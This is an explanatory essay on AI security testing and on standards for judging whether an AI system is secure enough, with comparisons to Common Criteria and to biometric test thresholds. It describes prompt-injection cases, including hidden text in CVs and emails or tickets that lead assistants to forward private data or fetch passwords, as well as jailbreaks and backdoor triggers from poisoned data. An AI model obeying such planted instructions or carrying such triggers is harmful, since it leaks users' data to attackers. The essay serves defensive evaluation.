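# When an AI system is secure enough: standard criteria and the limits of automated security testing

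## How AI systems are attacked and how their security is tested

AI security means protecting systems that use machine learning from people who try to manipulate, disable, misuse or steal them. It draws on conventional computer security, which deals with software, networks and access rights, and on adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks that exploit how a model learns from data. Organisations now connect AI to their documents, mailboxes and databases, and someone must first judge whether the combined system is secure enough to use. Much of the evidence comes from software that sends attacks to the system and counts how many succeed.

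An AI model is a trained network, a very large set of numbers called weights that turn an input into an output. An AI system is the model plus its prompts, data sources, tools, permissions, interfaces and infrastructure. Attackers face the whole system, but many published tests measure only the model.

Suppose a company gives its staff an AI assistant. When an employee types a question, the software searches the company's internal documents for relevant passages and adds them to the model's input, along with the question and a standing set of instructions called the system prompt. The model then writes an answer. This method is called retrieval-augmented generation. The assistant can also send email. When the model outputs a request in the right format, the surrounding software sends the message and feeds the result back to the model. This loop makes the assistant an agent. An outside developer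 trained the model, while the company wrote the system prompt, chose the documents and set the permissions.

### What attackers do

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classifies attacks on machine learning by what the attacker can access. Some attackers can only send queries, while others can alter the material the system reads, the training data, or the model itself. Attackers also differ in how much they know about the system, from everything, including the weights (a white-box attack), to almost nothing (a black-box attack).

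Anyone who can type into the assistant can try a jailbreak, an input that gets the model to produce content its developer meant it to refuse. Common methods include role-play and putting the request into an encoding that the safety training did not cover. In a direct prompt injection, the user's input overrides the application developer's instructions, for instance to make the assistant reveal its system prompt or misuse its email tool. The two attacks overlap, and writers do not always distinguish between them.

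In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker plants instructions in material that the system will later read, so they don't need direct access to the system. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a language model to score CVs and a candidate who hides text in his CV ordering the model to approve him for interview. The consequences can be more serious when the model has access to email. NIST describes a model in an email client that forwards private messages to an attacker's inbox after it processes a malicious email, and another that sends the malicious email to everyone in the user's contact list. The victim of an indirect injection is usually the user. This is probably the most worrying attack for the company assistant, because anyone who can get a file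 into the document store, such as a supplier sending a PDF, can try it.

An adversarial example is an input with small changes, often too slight for a person to notice, that cause the model to give a wrong output. A common example is a stop sign altered so that an image classifier labels it as a speed limit sign.

Some attackers try to copy or steal the model itself. In model extraction, they send the model many queries and use its answers to reconstruct its behaviour or some of its parameters. NIST reports that researchers have recovered part of the internal structure of commercial language models this way, though extracting an exact copy is not feasible. In weight theft, attackers take the file that contains the model's weights, through a break-in or with an insider's help. They then have the complete model, and can experiment on it without limit and retrain it until it no longer refuses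 any request.

Other attacks happen before the company has installed anything. In data poisoning, the attacker inserts or alters training data so that the model learns a behaviour the attacker chose, such as obeying a secret trigger phrase. This can be cheap because some training datasets are lists of web addresses, and an attacker may be able to buy a few of the listed domains and change their content. In a supply-chain compromise, the attacker tampers with a component that somebody else supplies, such as a pre-trained model, a software library or a plugin. NIST cites work in which a hidden trigger in a pre-trained model survived both the customer's further training and additional safety training.

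The assistant is also exposed to ordinary hacking. An attacker could use a stolen password or a bug in the software that opens PDFs. NIST leaves such attacks to the existing taxonomies of computer security, which is sensible for researchers, but attackers have no reason to limit themselves to one kind of attack.

### Four kinds of test

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items and a fixed scoring method, used to compare models. HarmBench and JailbreakBench measure how often jailbreaks succeed against models. AgentDojo measures whether instructions hidden in the data that tools return can hijack an agent. The company can look up such a score for its assistant's model, but the tests behind that score didn't include the company's documents, filters or email permissions.

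An automated scan runs a library of attacks against one target. A company runs the scanner on its own assistant and gets a list of the attacks that worked.

In a penetration test, people with permission try to break into an agreed part of the system and show how far they get. For example, they might log in as a junior employee and try to retrieve board minutes from the search index. *AI security testing*, a guide from the AI Exchange of the software-security foundation OWASP, classifies penetration testing as conventional security. It also extends penetration testing to four layers of agent systems: the model's reasoning, tool execution, infrastructure, and messages between agents.

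Red teaming is an open-ended search for weaknesses by people or programs that play the attacker. It can start from a goal, such as stealing a salary file, without prescribing a method. An attack may span many conversations, and it may also exploit staff. If a human must approve each outgoing email, for example, the guide suggests testing whether false urgency, or fatigue after 200 approvals, leads that person to approve an email they should have rejected.

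People use these terms more loosely than the definitions suggest. The OWASP guide treats AI security testing as a part of red teaming, and many people call an automated scan "automated red teaming". The difference matters because a scan can try only the attacks that are built into it or that its programs can generate. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari, 2026) reports lessons from practitioners who had red-teamed 100 generative AI products. They held that red teaming differs from benchmarking, that automation widens coverage (the share of relevant attacks, components and conditions that the tests reach), and that human oversight remains indispensable. The review reports these lessons second-hand, and they are based on experience rather than measurement.

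### Inside an automated test suite

An automated test suite is software that sends attacks to a system, scores the responses and reports the result without a person at each step. *AVISE* (Lempinen, Kemppainen and Raesalmi, 2026) describes an open-source framework from the University of Oulu for building such suites. The framework's layout is a good guide to the parts of a suite.

A security test first needs a source of attacks. The simplest is a fixed list of prompts, but it works badly over a conversation of several turns because the prompts soon stop fitting the target's replies. Lempinen and colleagues built a test of 25 multi-turn jailbreak attempts and ran it against nine models. To keep the conversation coherent, a second language model can rewrite each prompt after the first based on the target's last reply. The OWASP AI Exchange guide adds that testers should fit the attacks to the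 target. For example, they might try to make a car dealer's chatbot quote a price, or make the company assistant email a confidential file to a stranger. Testers should then vary the wording, encoding and formatting, in case a filter blocks only the version already on its list.

The next part is the connection to the target, usually through the same programming interface that other software uses. If the suite connects directly to the bare model, it misses the filters and permissions around the model. The OWASP guide recommends going through the system's own interface, with the model version, prompts, tools and permissions that the company uses in production. To test indirect injection, the tester plants an attack in a document, loads it through the real intake process, and confirms that a search returns it before checking whether the model acts on it. Without that confirmation, a harmless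 result might mean only that the search never found the document.

The judge is the program or model that decides whether an attack succeeded. Sometimes a search pattern is enough. For example, the guide pairs a request for John's phone number with a check for any series of digits, though that check would also match an invoice number. When an attack tries to trigger an action, it is better to monitor what the system does. The guide's example is a support ticket with white text on a white background that instructs the assistant to fetch the main database password. The judge checks for a call to the password tool, followed by any tool call that sends data outside. When no pattern exists, as with dangerous advice in prose, the suite uses another language model as the judge, or a person reads the output.

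The last part is the report, which in AVISE contains the settings, the full conversations, the verdict on every case, summary statistics, and a summary with suggested repairs, written by a language model. Lempinen and colleagues print an example report that includes a warning that 25 runs are fewer than the suggested 100 and advice to have a human review critical evaluations.

Several established tools do some or all of this work. The table follows a comparison by Lempinen and colleagues, which they adapted from an earlier survey. They have their own framework to compare with these tools, and tools change quickly, so the right-hand column may be biased or out of date.

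| Tool | What it is for | Reported weakness |
|---|---|---|
| garak | Scanning language models for known vulnerabilities | Heavy reliance on fixed attack sets; high margin of error |
| PyRIT | Automating red teaming of generative AI | Much prompt-writing by the user; no formal reports |
| Giskard | Testing language models with attacks fitted to a description of the target | No separate configuration of individual test cases |
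| Purple Llama | Evaluating generative AI, including the code it writes, and filtering its inputs and outputs | Narrow focus on insecure code |
| Adversarial Robustness Toolbox | Attacking and defending models that handle images, audio, video, text or tables | Limited on language; demands expertise |

A security testing tool can't find attacks it doesn't test for. According to the OWASP guide's chart, the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox covers adversarial examples, model extraction and some poisoning, but not direct or indirect prompt injection. If a company ran it on the assistant and found no problems, it still wouldn't know whether a prompt injection in the supplier's PDF would work.

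### Why AI differs from ordinary software under test

A developer can usually reproduce a test failure in a conventional program, find the faulty code, correct it and run the test again, but each of these steps is harder with a language model.

Attack results on AI systems are hard to reproduce. A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and most systems pick each token partly at random from the likely candidates, so the same attack may fail once and work the next time even if nothing has changed. The OWASP guide therefore calls for testers to repeat their runs and report how often an attack works instead of a single pass or fail. Srivastava and colleagues similarly point out that the attack success rate, the share of test attacks that the judge counts as successful, describes one session, and an auditor who repeats the test may get a different figure.

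Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a form field and the database executes it. Web developers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which send the command and the data to the database separately so that it cannot execute the data. Language models have no equivalent. The system prompt, the employee's question and the supplier's PDF all reach the model as one sequence of tokens, and the model predicts what comes next. Developers can mark some passages as data or train the model to prioritise the system prompt, and both make attacks less likely to succeed. Blocking known phrases helps less, because an attacker can reword a command. David C concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete remedy. His argument depends on how current language models work, so a different design could overturn it. NIST also finds that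 current defences do not fully protect against every technique.

Finally, the weakness often lies somewhere in the model's weights, not in a line of code that developers can correct. NIST warns that organisations may be unable to audit weights as they audit open-source code. Retraining the model or adding a filter may stop an attack, but nobody can point to the defect and show that it is gone. NIST also cites a theoretical result that if a model has any probability at all of showing an unwanted behaviour, a prompt exists that will trigger it, even after training that makes the behaviour rarer. The result does not establish how long an attacker would need to find that prompt, and NIST still considers testing worthwhile because it can make an attack require more resources than many attackers will commit.

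Some flaws in the assistant are ordinary bugs with ordinary fixes. For example, the search index might ignore access rights and return the board minutes to a junior employee. The OWASP guide has testers query the index directly, without the model, and counts such a leak as a failure even if the model then declines to use the passage. David C wants more of the defence to sit in this conventional layer, where it can be checked. He thinks a model should have no more privileges than an outside party while it processes that party's material. An assistant that had just read a supplier's PDF would then be unable to send email on the company's behalf.

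### The missing criterion

Once the company has a benchmark score for the model, a scan of the assistant, a penetration tester's findings and a red team's report, it still needs a rule for turning them into a decision. Lempinen and colleagues encounter this problem when they discuss the limits of their framework. They observe that researchers discover new weaknesses as fast as others publish defences against the old ones. They argue that extending the framework to evaluate a system's full security posture (how well the whole system, including its operation and upkeep, withstands the attackers it is likely to face) would take unrealistic resources until the field has "standardized criteria for determining whether an AI system is secure enough". Until then, they want human evaluators to use the framework as an aid to their own judgement.

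That argument contains two claims, and one could be true without the other. The first is that attacks keep changing and no test suite includes them all. The second is that there is no agreed standard to measure the results against. A standard would define what testers should look for and when they may stop, but it would not by itself supply the missing tests. NIST's taxonomy does not provide such a standard. It makes no recommendation on how much risk is acceptable, on the ground that the answer depends on the application. Whether the Oulu position holds therefore depends on what a standard for "secure enough" would have to specify, and on how much of that an automated test could ever check.

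## What "secure enough" means

A system is "secure enough" only for a stated use, against stated attackers who spend a stated effort, over a stated period, and with a residual risk (the risk that remains after the defences are in place) that someone accepts. If any of these terms is left unstated, two people can agree on every fact about the company assistant and still disagree about whether it is secure enough.

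NIST's glossary entry for *adequate security* lists five definitions from US government documents, four of which require security commensurate with the risk. The fifth, from NIST's *Engineering Trustworthy Secure Systems* (2022), requires a system to meet a minimum tolerable level of security and to be as secure as reasonably practicable, meaning that any further improvement would do disproportionate damage to cost, schedule or performance. NIST acknowledges that this judgement is subjective and depends on context, and that the required level may rise while the system is in use. Under *Measuring Security*, a training card for British defence projects, whether a system is secure enough depends on its use, the consequences of failure and the adversaries. None of these definitions includes the attacker's effort, which a tester needs in order to know when to stop.

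### Secure, safe, robust, compliant

Calling a system "secure" without qualification implies that it is protected from everything. In the competition to choose the US Advanced Encryption Standard, the designers of a cipher called DFC offered a proof of its security. According to NIST's *Status Report on the First Round*, the proof covered only some forms of attack under one mathematical model, and researchers attacked weakened versions of DFC using methods outside that model. The designers acknowledged that provable security is no panacea outside its domain. Unqualified claims are still common. *Considering ethical issues in evaluation studies on remote patient monitoring* (2026) found that 82.6% of the studies it covers gave little or no information on privacy and security measures, and some simply called their tools "secure".

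Safety includes harm that nobody intended. If the company assistant misreads a manual and tells a technician to skip a step, the technician could get hurt even though no attacker was involved and every defence worked.

Researchers usually call a model robust if hostile input does not change its behaviour. A system can be secure even if its model is not robust. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) describes an agent that looks up Alice's account number and then summarises an email for her. The email contains an instruction to fetch a web address with the account number in it, and the model obeys. In one version of the agent, the surrounding software withdraws the web tool as soon as the agent reads untrusted content. The call then fails and the attacker sees nothing, even though the model followed the instruction.

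A compliant system follows the written rules. In *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, Cormac Herley (2016) says he has used a password of six lowercase letters at a major online retailer for fifteen years without incident. Many password policies would reject that password, so compliance with them can't have protected the account, although the lack of incidents doesn't prove the password secure.

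A system may also have no known vulnerabilities only because nobody has found them yet. Herley and van Oorschot (2017), in *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit*, recall that defenders commonly assumed attackers who could not inject their own code could not run anything malicious. Systems that relied on this assumption were already vulnerable before researchers demonstrated return-oriented programming, an attack that strings together fragments of a program's own legitimate code.

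### Herley's argument

Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, argues that a large class of security claims can never meet contrary evidence. His reasoning runs as follows.

1. To call something secure is to claim that bad outcomes will not happen to the asset it protects. This is a claim about the future.
2. A successful attack shows that a thing is insecure. A period without one does not show that it is secure, because the attack may not have come yet.
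3. So nobody can ever observe that a thing is secure.
4. "Measure X is necessary for security" means that nothing without X is secure. To refute it, someone would have to produce a secure thing that lacks X.
5. By step 3, nobody can do that. No observation can refute a claim that a measure is necessary.

In practice, security measures accumulate, because a new attack can justify adding one but no evidence can justify dropping one. Herley gives the example of advice to use a different password for every account. A unique password is sufficient to stop a breach at one site from spreading to another. Someone who treated it as necessary for 100 accounts, with passwords of reasonable strength, would have to memorise 4,525 random bits, comparable to the first 1,362 decimal places of π.

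Claims that a measure is sufficient are better because they can be refuted. For example, one correct guess would refute the claim that random passwords longer than 40 characters are secure against guessing.

Herley considers defining security as meeting a list of goals. An auditor can observe whether a system meets them, but an attacker may use a method that the list omits, and no observation can show that a goal on the list was unnecessary. Herley also considers proving that a bad outcome cannot happen. Such a proof needs assumptions about what attackers can do, and these may not match the real system. Herley and van Oorschot describe an attack on a variant of SSH, the protocol for remote login, that already had a security proof. The proof's model had left out differences in how real implementations report errors.

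Even the weaker claim that a measure "improves security" is hard to test. If a study finds no difference between people who adopt the measure and people who don't, a defender can reply that the measure only helps during an attack, just as lifeboats only help when a ship sinks. And if an attack hits one user in a million each year, a study would probably have to follow millions of users for several years to detect any benefit.

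### Can a limited claim be wrong?

Herley makes an exception for claims that cover a fixed time interval. A period without an attack then counts as evidence, because once the interval is over anyone can check whether the bad outcome occurred. He also accepts that a claim becomes testable if its author specifies the conditions under which the measure should make an observable difference. One reply to his argument is therefore to limit the claim. For example, the company might claim that, for the next twelve months, no supplier who can only send in documents and who spends less than 40 hours will get the assistant to email a payroll record to an outsider. A tester who does this in 30 hours has refuted the claim. The conditions have to be specific, because nobody can show that a vague one, such as Herley's example of "a sufficiently motivated attacker", was met.

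*Conference Report*, on the 1996 computer-assurance conference COMPASS, summarises an experiment in which two researchers at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden measured the effort needed to breach a system by having students try to break into it. The times between breaches appeared to follow an exponential distribution with a mean of four hours. Under that distribution, the chance of a breach within eight hours is 1 − e⁻², or about 86%, so the system would probably not have lasted a working day. The figure applies only to those students and that system. Professional intruders would presumably have a different distribution, so a measure of effort must specify the attacker.

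The reply only partly succeeds. A claim that could have failed a test and didn't may still be false. The company also can't learn from the test whether real suppliers will spend 40 hours or 400. Herley points out that if defenders overestimate what attackers can do, nothing they observe will correct the mistake. Staged tests are still much better than real incidents for refuting claims about effort, because after a real breach the company may never learn how long the attacker worked, so it could always insist that the attacker exceeded the limit.

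A sufficiency criterion is a published rule that says what evidence makes a system secure enough. It claims that systems that pass are secure enough for a given use, and a successful attack within the stated terms refutes that claim. Saying that systems that fail are not secure enough is a claim of necessity, so Herley's argument applies to it in full. A standards body may still impose this second claim as a rule for buyers, but it should not present it as an empirical finding.

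### Eight things a criterion must fix

The definition includes a system and its use, attackers, effort, a risk, and a period. A criterion has to specify each of these in a form that a tester can apply. It also needs a test procedure and a rule for counting successes, so that the claim can be refuted, and it has to identify who accepts the residual risk.

The verdict covers only what is inside the system boundary, where the data matter as much as the software. In another of Dongol's examples, Alice lets her agent send her calendar to anyone who asks for a meeting. An attacker emails the agent an instruction to send the calendar, and the model follows it, but the attacker learns only what he could have learned by asking for a meeting. If the agent's memory also holds a password reset code and the email asks for that too, following the instruction causes a serious leak. A test that only recorded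 whether the model followed the instruction would give both cases the same score.

A strong claim can hold up when its scope is well defined. *The HACMS program*, an account of US military research on verified software, describes John Regehr's tests of C compilers, including CompCert, which has a mathematical proof of correctness. He found bugs in CompCert's front end and hardware model, where the proof had relied on assumptions. But six processor-years of testing the compiler's middle section turned up none of the errors he had found in every other compiler.

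The threat model defines what the defenders protect, from whom, and what access and means the attacker has. Dongol shows that a small difference in access can determine whether an agent is secure. Suppose the agent may send a message only if Alice has approved its exact text, and an injected instruction tells it to send a private value. The software blocks the message unless that value equals the approved reply, in which case the reply goes out one step early. An attacker who sees only the content and order of messages learns nothing, but one who can also time them learns whether the private value matches the reply.

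A common mistake is to claim that a system is secure without defining the attacker. *Biological Complexity and Cryptographic Secrecy* (2026) audits 24 security claims in 12 studies of encryption keys derived from biological data and finds none fully supported, often because the studies defined no attacker.

Attacker effort is the time, skill, knowledge, access and equipment that a successful attack takes. Some established security standards score these in points. Frontier AI developers have been vaguer. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) examines Anthropic's criterion for a protection level called ASL-3, which concerned misuse by "threat actors with realistic access levels and resources". Two honest assessors could reach opposite verdicts under this criterion because it doesn't identify the threat actor or define "realistic". The paper recommends that it do both.

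A test must be able to produce the kind of evidence that the claim needs. *Securing the AI Agent* (2026) calls this the Evidence Sufficiency Principle. A program that checks version numbers can show that a server runs vulnerable software, but no number of runs will show whether an agent leaks its system prompt in conversation. Several of the encryption studies in the audit mistakenly treated passing a standard set of randomness tests as evidence of secrecy, but an attacker may be able to reproduce a key that looks random.

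The rule for counting a success must account for the randomness in a model's output. Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, suggest that a randomised system might count as protected against an attack when the probability of the harmful outcome is below a chosen value. The criterion must also define the harmful outcome, which could be that the model obeyed the attacker, that data left the system, or, as Dongol proposes, that the attacker learned something the uncorrupted agent would never have revealed to them.

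The threshold is the level of evidence that counts as a pass, and it depends on how much risk is acceptable. Majumdar and Chavan approach the question through the attacker's incentives. In their model the defender first decides how much to invest in security, and the attacker then decides how much effort to spend looking for a hole. Let r be the rate at which a unit of effort finds holes, m the rate at which the defender finds and fixes them first, v the value to the attacker of each day that a hole stays open, and μ the rate of repair after a break-in. A small unit of effort then has a chance of about r/m of beating the defender, and a hole is worth v/μ. If a unit of effort costs c, the attack stops paying when

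m × μ ≥ v × r / c.

Faster discovery and faster repair can therefore substitute for each other. In the model, a defender may also rationally stop short of full deterrence, because it can cost more than the losses it prevents. The model suits extortionists and thieves, who weigh risks and expenses against gains, better than it suits spies. Quick repair would also do little for the people listed in a stolen payroll file, because the file loses its secrecy in the first minute.

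A verdict also needs to state how long it is valid and which changes would end it early. Majumdar and Chavan cite evidence that further training can undo a model's safety training, so a fix that worked when tested may no longer work a few months later. A new tool, a new document source or a longer input limit can also allow attacks that were not possible during testing.

Finally, the criterion should name the person who signs off on the system and the people whose losses that person must count. NIST leaves the scope of security to the system's stakeholders, who may not agree. In Majumdar and Chavan's model, the defender weighs its spending against its own losses. But when payroll data leak, much of the harm falls on employees, so a company that counts only its own losses will accept too much risk on their behalf.

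### The same result, two verdicts

Suppose the company is considering two versions of its assistant. One searches published product manuals and cannot send email. The other can read payroll records and send email. Both use the same model and accept documents from suppliers. The numbers in the table are illustrative.

| Element | Public manuals, no email | Payroll data and email |
|---|---|---|
| System boundary | Model, system prompt, search index, chat interface | The same, plus payroll database, access rights, email tool and the staff who approve messages |
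| Threat model | A supplier who hides text in a document | The same supplier, and an employee curious about colleagues' pay |
| Attacker effort | One day with public tools | Several weeks of skilled work |
| Test procedure | Automated scan through the real interface | Scan, penetration test and red teaming |
| Counting a success | The assistant gives a false answer of the attacker's choosing | A payroll record reaches anyone without a right to it |
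| Threshold | At most 2 successes per 100 attempts | No success within the stated effort |
| Period of validity | One year, or until someone adds a tool or a private source | Three months, or until any change of model, prompt or permission |
| Who decides | Head of the department | A director, after consulting staff representatives |

An automated suite now plants 500 documents in each version, and each time the model follows the hidden instruction in 5 of them, a rate of 1%. For the manuals assistant, the worst outcome is a wrong answer to an employee, who can check the cited manual. The rate is below the 2% limit, and the head of department can reasonably approve this assistant.

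The payroll assistant fails. The model obeyed 5 of the 500 test documents, and if those documents told it to email payroll records and the software carried out the instructions, five sets of records left the company. A supplier who sends 100 invoices could expect about one to work. If payroll data also make an open vulnerability 50 times as valuable to a thief, then by the inequality above, the product of the discovery and repair rates must be 50 times as large to deter the thief. The company could follow David C's advice and withdraw the email tool whenever the assistant reads a supplier's document. The model would probably still obey 5 documents in 500, but it could no longer email anything out when it did, and the company would have a new system to assess.

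### Should there be a common threshold?

A buyer comparing two suppliers needs a pass mark that applies to both. Without a published one, the company launching an assistant sets its own, possibly after it has seen the results. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) cites a World Economic Forum report in which only 37% of organisations had a process for evaluating the security of AI tools before deployment. It also draws on the views of more than 20 experts. In its ranking of the ten most cost-effective priorities, technical standards for AI security came seventh and specifications for demanding red teaming came second. The paper discloses that several of its authors work for Irregular, a company that sells such testing and helped to design the study. Independent reviewers checked the work for bias, but the ranking is still better evidence that specialists want standards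 than that standards would work.

Uses of AI may differ too much for one threshold. *SoK* (2026), a study of AI in critical infrastructure, lists assurances that operators need, including a limit on detection time, a safe fallback and a procedure for quarantining a model. An assistant that searches published manuals needs hardly any of this. A single threshold would not suit both, but a handful of levels might, each with its own attackers, effort and threshold. Companies will argue for the lowest level, though. An administrator can also move an assistant up a level in a minute by switching on email, so the level has to apply to the configuration rather than the product.

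Publishing a target also encourages developers to optimise for it. A developer who knows the test attacks can train a model to refuse those and little else. The usual remedy is to publish the method and the pass mark but hold back some of the attacks. This helps, but developers learn something from every score they receive, so someone has to keep replacing the hidden attacks, and outsiders can't check hidden tests for mistakes. Hiding attacks also doesn't stop a developer from passing with software that denies every action. Dongol notes that such software passes his criterion trivially, and he wants a separate check that the agent still completes its tasks. Any common threshold would need one as well.

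The most serious problem with security criteria is probably that they become outdated. Majumdar and Chavan prove that testing and repair can eliminate a fixed list of N attacks if each open attack has at least a probability ε of discovery in every round, every repair works, and later changes preserve the repairs. The probability that any attack remains open after t rounds is then at most N(1 − ε)ᵗ. With 1,000 attacks and a 1% chance of discovery per round, 991 rounds are enough for 95% confidence that none is left. But new attacks can be added to the list. When developers lengthened the input that models accept, they made many-shot jailbreaking possible, which steers a model with a long series of examples. If the list grows without limit, defenders may eventually repair each attack and still always have some attack open.

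The natural remedy is to give both requirements and verdicts expiry dates. Letting a requirement lapse unless someone justifies it again would weaken Herley's ratchet, although the new justification would still rest partly on judgement. Some changes should end a verdict before its expiry date. If the assistant's supplier replaces the model, for example, the verdict should end that day, even if the certificate has ten months left.

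## Security standards that already set pass marks

Other fields had to decide what "secure enough" means long before language models were given access to email. Common Criteria, a standard for IT products, sets a minimum for how much effort a successful attack must take. Biometric standards limit how often attacks may succeed. FIPS 140-3, for encryption, and IEC 62443, for industrial plants, rely mainly on lists of required features. Two laboratories applying the same standard to the same product can reach much the same verdict, but each standard leaves out something that matters for AI.

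### Common Criteria and the cost of an attack

Common Criteria (ISO/IEC 15408) is an international standard for certifying products such as operating systems, firewalls and smart cards. A laboratory evaluates the product and a national body issues the certificate. The target of evaluation is the exact product, or part of a product, that the laboratory examines. A protection profile sets out the threats and security requirements for a type of product. The vendor then writes a security target, which sets out the threats and security requirements for its own product and states how capable an attacker the product should resist.

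The evaluation method has its own standard, ISO/IEC 18045, also available as Common Criteria's *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022). The standard has five levels of vulnerability analysis, AVA_VAN.1 to AVA_VAN.5. At every level, the evaluator looks for weaknesses and tries to exploit them.

| Level | How the evaluator looks for weaknesses | Attacker the product must resist | Lowest score a working attack may have |
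|---|---|---|---|
| AVA_VAN.1 | Search of public sources | Basic | 10 |
| AVA_VAN.2 | The same, plus an unstructured analysis of the product's documents | Basic | 10 |
| AVA_VAN.3 | Search that includes academic research, plus a closer look at suspicious areas | Enhanced-Basic | 14 |
| AVA_VAN.4 | Planned, methodical analysis of all the design evidence | Moderate | 20 |
| AVA_VAN.5 | As for AVA_VAN.4 | High | 25 |

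The last column is the pass mark. When an attack works, the evaluator scores the effort it took on five factors and adds up the points. An attack worth 21 points fails a product that claims AVA_VAN.5 but not one that claims AVA_VAN.4. The pass mark also limits testing, because under the Swedish Certification Body for IT Security's *Scheme Note 22* (2022), evaluators do not have to test weaknesses that only an attacker stronger than the product claims to resist could exploit.

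One worked example in Common Criteria is a terminal with a PIN of at least four digits. No digit may repeat, and runs such as 4567 are not allowed, which leaves 10 × 9 × 8 × 7 − 14 = 5,026 four-digit PINs. A lockout limits the attacker to 60 guesses an hour, so the average attack needs 2,513 guesses and takes about 42 hours. A layman with no special equipment could do it, and the attack scores 1 point, so the terminal fails every level. An evaluator can work this out on paper, but can't do the same for a language model because nobody can count the wordings that might hijack it.

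### Scoring a prompt injection

Suppose a supplier wants payroll records from the version of the company assistant that can read them and send email. He builds a copy of the assistant around the same model and spends four days finding hidden text that works on it. He reads technical notes, which the company shares under a confidentiality agreement, to learn how the real assistant calls its email tool. Then he spends a week sending invoices that contain the text until one succeeds. Afterwards he posts the text and the technical details on a forum, and a second supplier pastes the text into a few invoices of her own.

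| Factor | Range of points | First supplier | Second supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 0 (up to a day) to 19 (over six months) | Under two weeks: 2 | Under a day: 0 |
| Expertise | 0 (layman) to 8 (experts in several fields) | Proficient: 3 | Layman: 0 |
| Knowledge of the target | 0 (public) to 11 (known to a few insiders) | Restricted: 3 | Public: 0 |
| Window of opportunity | 0 (unlimited access) to 10 (a month or more, or at least 100 samples) | Under a month: 4 | Under a day: 1 |
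| Equipment | 0 (standard) to 9 (several kinds of bespoke equipment) | Standard: 0 | Standard: 0 |
| Total | | 12 | 1 |

At 12 points the assistant could still pass AVA_VAN.2, though not AVA_VAN.3. At 1 point it fails every level, although nobody has changed the assistant. The points for elapsed time cover both finding the attack and carrying it out, and a prompt injection that took a long time to find can be copied in moments. An evaluator who scored the attack after the forum post would give it 1 point, because Common Criteria counts downloaded attack scripts as standard equipment. However, the company may have received its certificate the month before the post appeared.

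Other factors also fit AI badly. Information known to a few insiders is worth 11 points, but an assistant may reveal its system prompt in conversation. A layman can get another language model to write the attacks. The window of opportunity factor is partly based on how many samples of the product the attacker needs, which makes sense for chips that may break under attack. But someone with a copy of the model can practise on it for months without using anything up or alerting anyone.

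The score also depends little on how reliably an attack works. Common Criteria leaves unlikely chance events out of the basic calculation, although an evaluator may cite them to justify a different rating. A prompt injection that works on one invoice in 100 could therefore get much the same score as one that works every time.

Two laboratories may also disagree about the points, which are not mathematically proven, according to Common Criteria. If a second laboratory classed the company's technical notes as sensitive instead of restricted, it would give them 7 points instead of 3. The total would rise to 16, and the assistant would pass AVA_VAN.3.

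### Biometric tests

Biometric unlocking is the closest precedent for testing AI, because laboratories attack a learned model and compare the success rate with a fixed limit. In a presentation attack, someone shows the sensor a fake, such as a printed photograph or a gelatin fingerprint. ISO/IEC 30107-3 covers how to test for these attacks and report the results, while certification schemes and device makers set the pass marks.

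The false accept rate, the older measure of biometric security, is how often the system mistakes one person for another when nobody is trying to fool it. According to SecureIDNews' *Biometrics in Android P operating system graded on new measures of security*, Android's security team added a spoof accept rate because the older measures did not account for an active attacker.

The FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025), from an industry association that certifies login technology, sorts attacks into three levels.

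| Level | Time | Skill | Equipment | Example for face recognition | Fakes in the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Under a day | Layman | Standard | Photograph on paper or a phone screen | 6 species |
| B | Under a week | Proficient | Standard or specialised | Paper mask, video of the person | 8 species |
| C | Over a week | Expert | Specialised or bespoke | Silicone mask | None |

A species is a set of fakes made in the same way, such as gelatin fingerprints from one recipe. The laboratory makes one fake of each of the 14 species for each of 15 volunteers, 210 in all, and presents each fake ten times, for 150 attempts per species and 2,100 in total. For components that unlock a device, each species may succeed in at most 15% of attempts at the lower certification levels (22 of 150) and 7% at the higher ones (10 of 150). Systems that compare a selfie with an identity document have a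 limit of 7% per species and another of 4% across all attempts. Without the limit per species, a single species could succeed in 84 of its 150 attempts (56%) while the overall rate stayed at 4%.

These limits have changed a lot. FIDO Alliance drafts from 2018 allowed attacks from most species to succeed up to 20% of the time, and attacks from the rest up to 50%. The limit was 7% by 2020, and a year later FIDO added the easier 15% level.

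Android's *Measure biometric unlock security* describes a two-phase test for biometric sensors. Testers first adjust the attack until they find the version that works best on the device, a step that a fixed list of attacks would miss. They then repeat that version and count the successes. Android sorts sensors into three classes. In the weakest, it allows a success rate of up to 40% for each species, or type of attack, but apps cannot use the sensor, and the phone asks for the PIN or password after three failed attempts or four idle hours.

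The strongest class still allows 7% of attempts to succeed. Critics quoted in Biometric Update's *Biometrics pros school Google on Android PAD specs* wanted a figure closer to 1%. Whether 7% is acceptable depends partly on how many attempts an attacker gets. The FIDO Alliance requires identity-checking systems to stop after five attempts. If each attempt had an independent 7% chance, the probability of at least one success in five would be 1 − 0.93⁵, or about 30%. That is high, but the attacker also needs a convincing fake of one particular person.

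The test works for biometrics because the task is narrow. The device accepts or rejects a face, everyone agrees which answer is right, and software can record the result. The FIDO Alliance also limits how often a device may reject its rightful user, to 5% or 7% depending on the level, so a device can't pass by rejecting everyone. Attacks also require physical work. Instructions for making fake fingerprints can spread online, but for each new victim someone has to obtain a new print, make a new mould and hold the cast against the sensor.

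These standards do not require a complete defence. Schuckers (2025), who helped edit the FIDO requirements, still describes detecting fakes as an unsolved problem. Laboratories also keep extending the tests. Biometric Update's *iBeta’s biometric presentation attack detection testing levels up* reports that the laboratory iBeta now offers a third level for sophisticated, targeted attacks.

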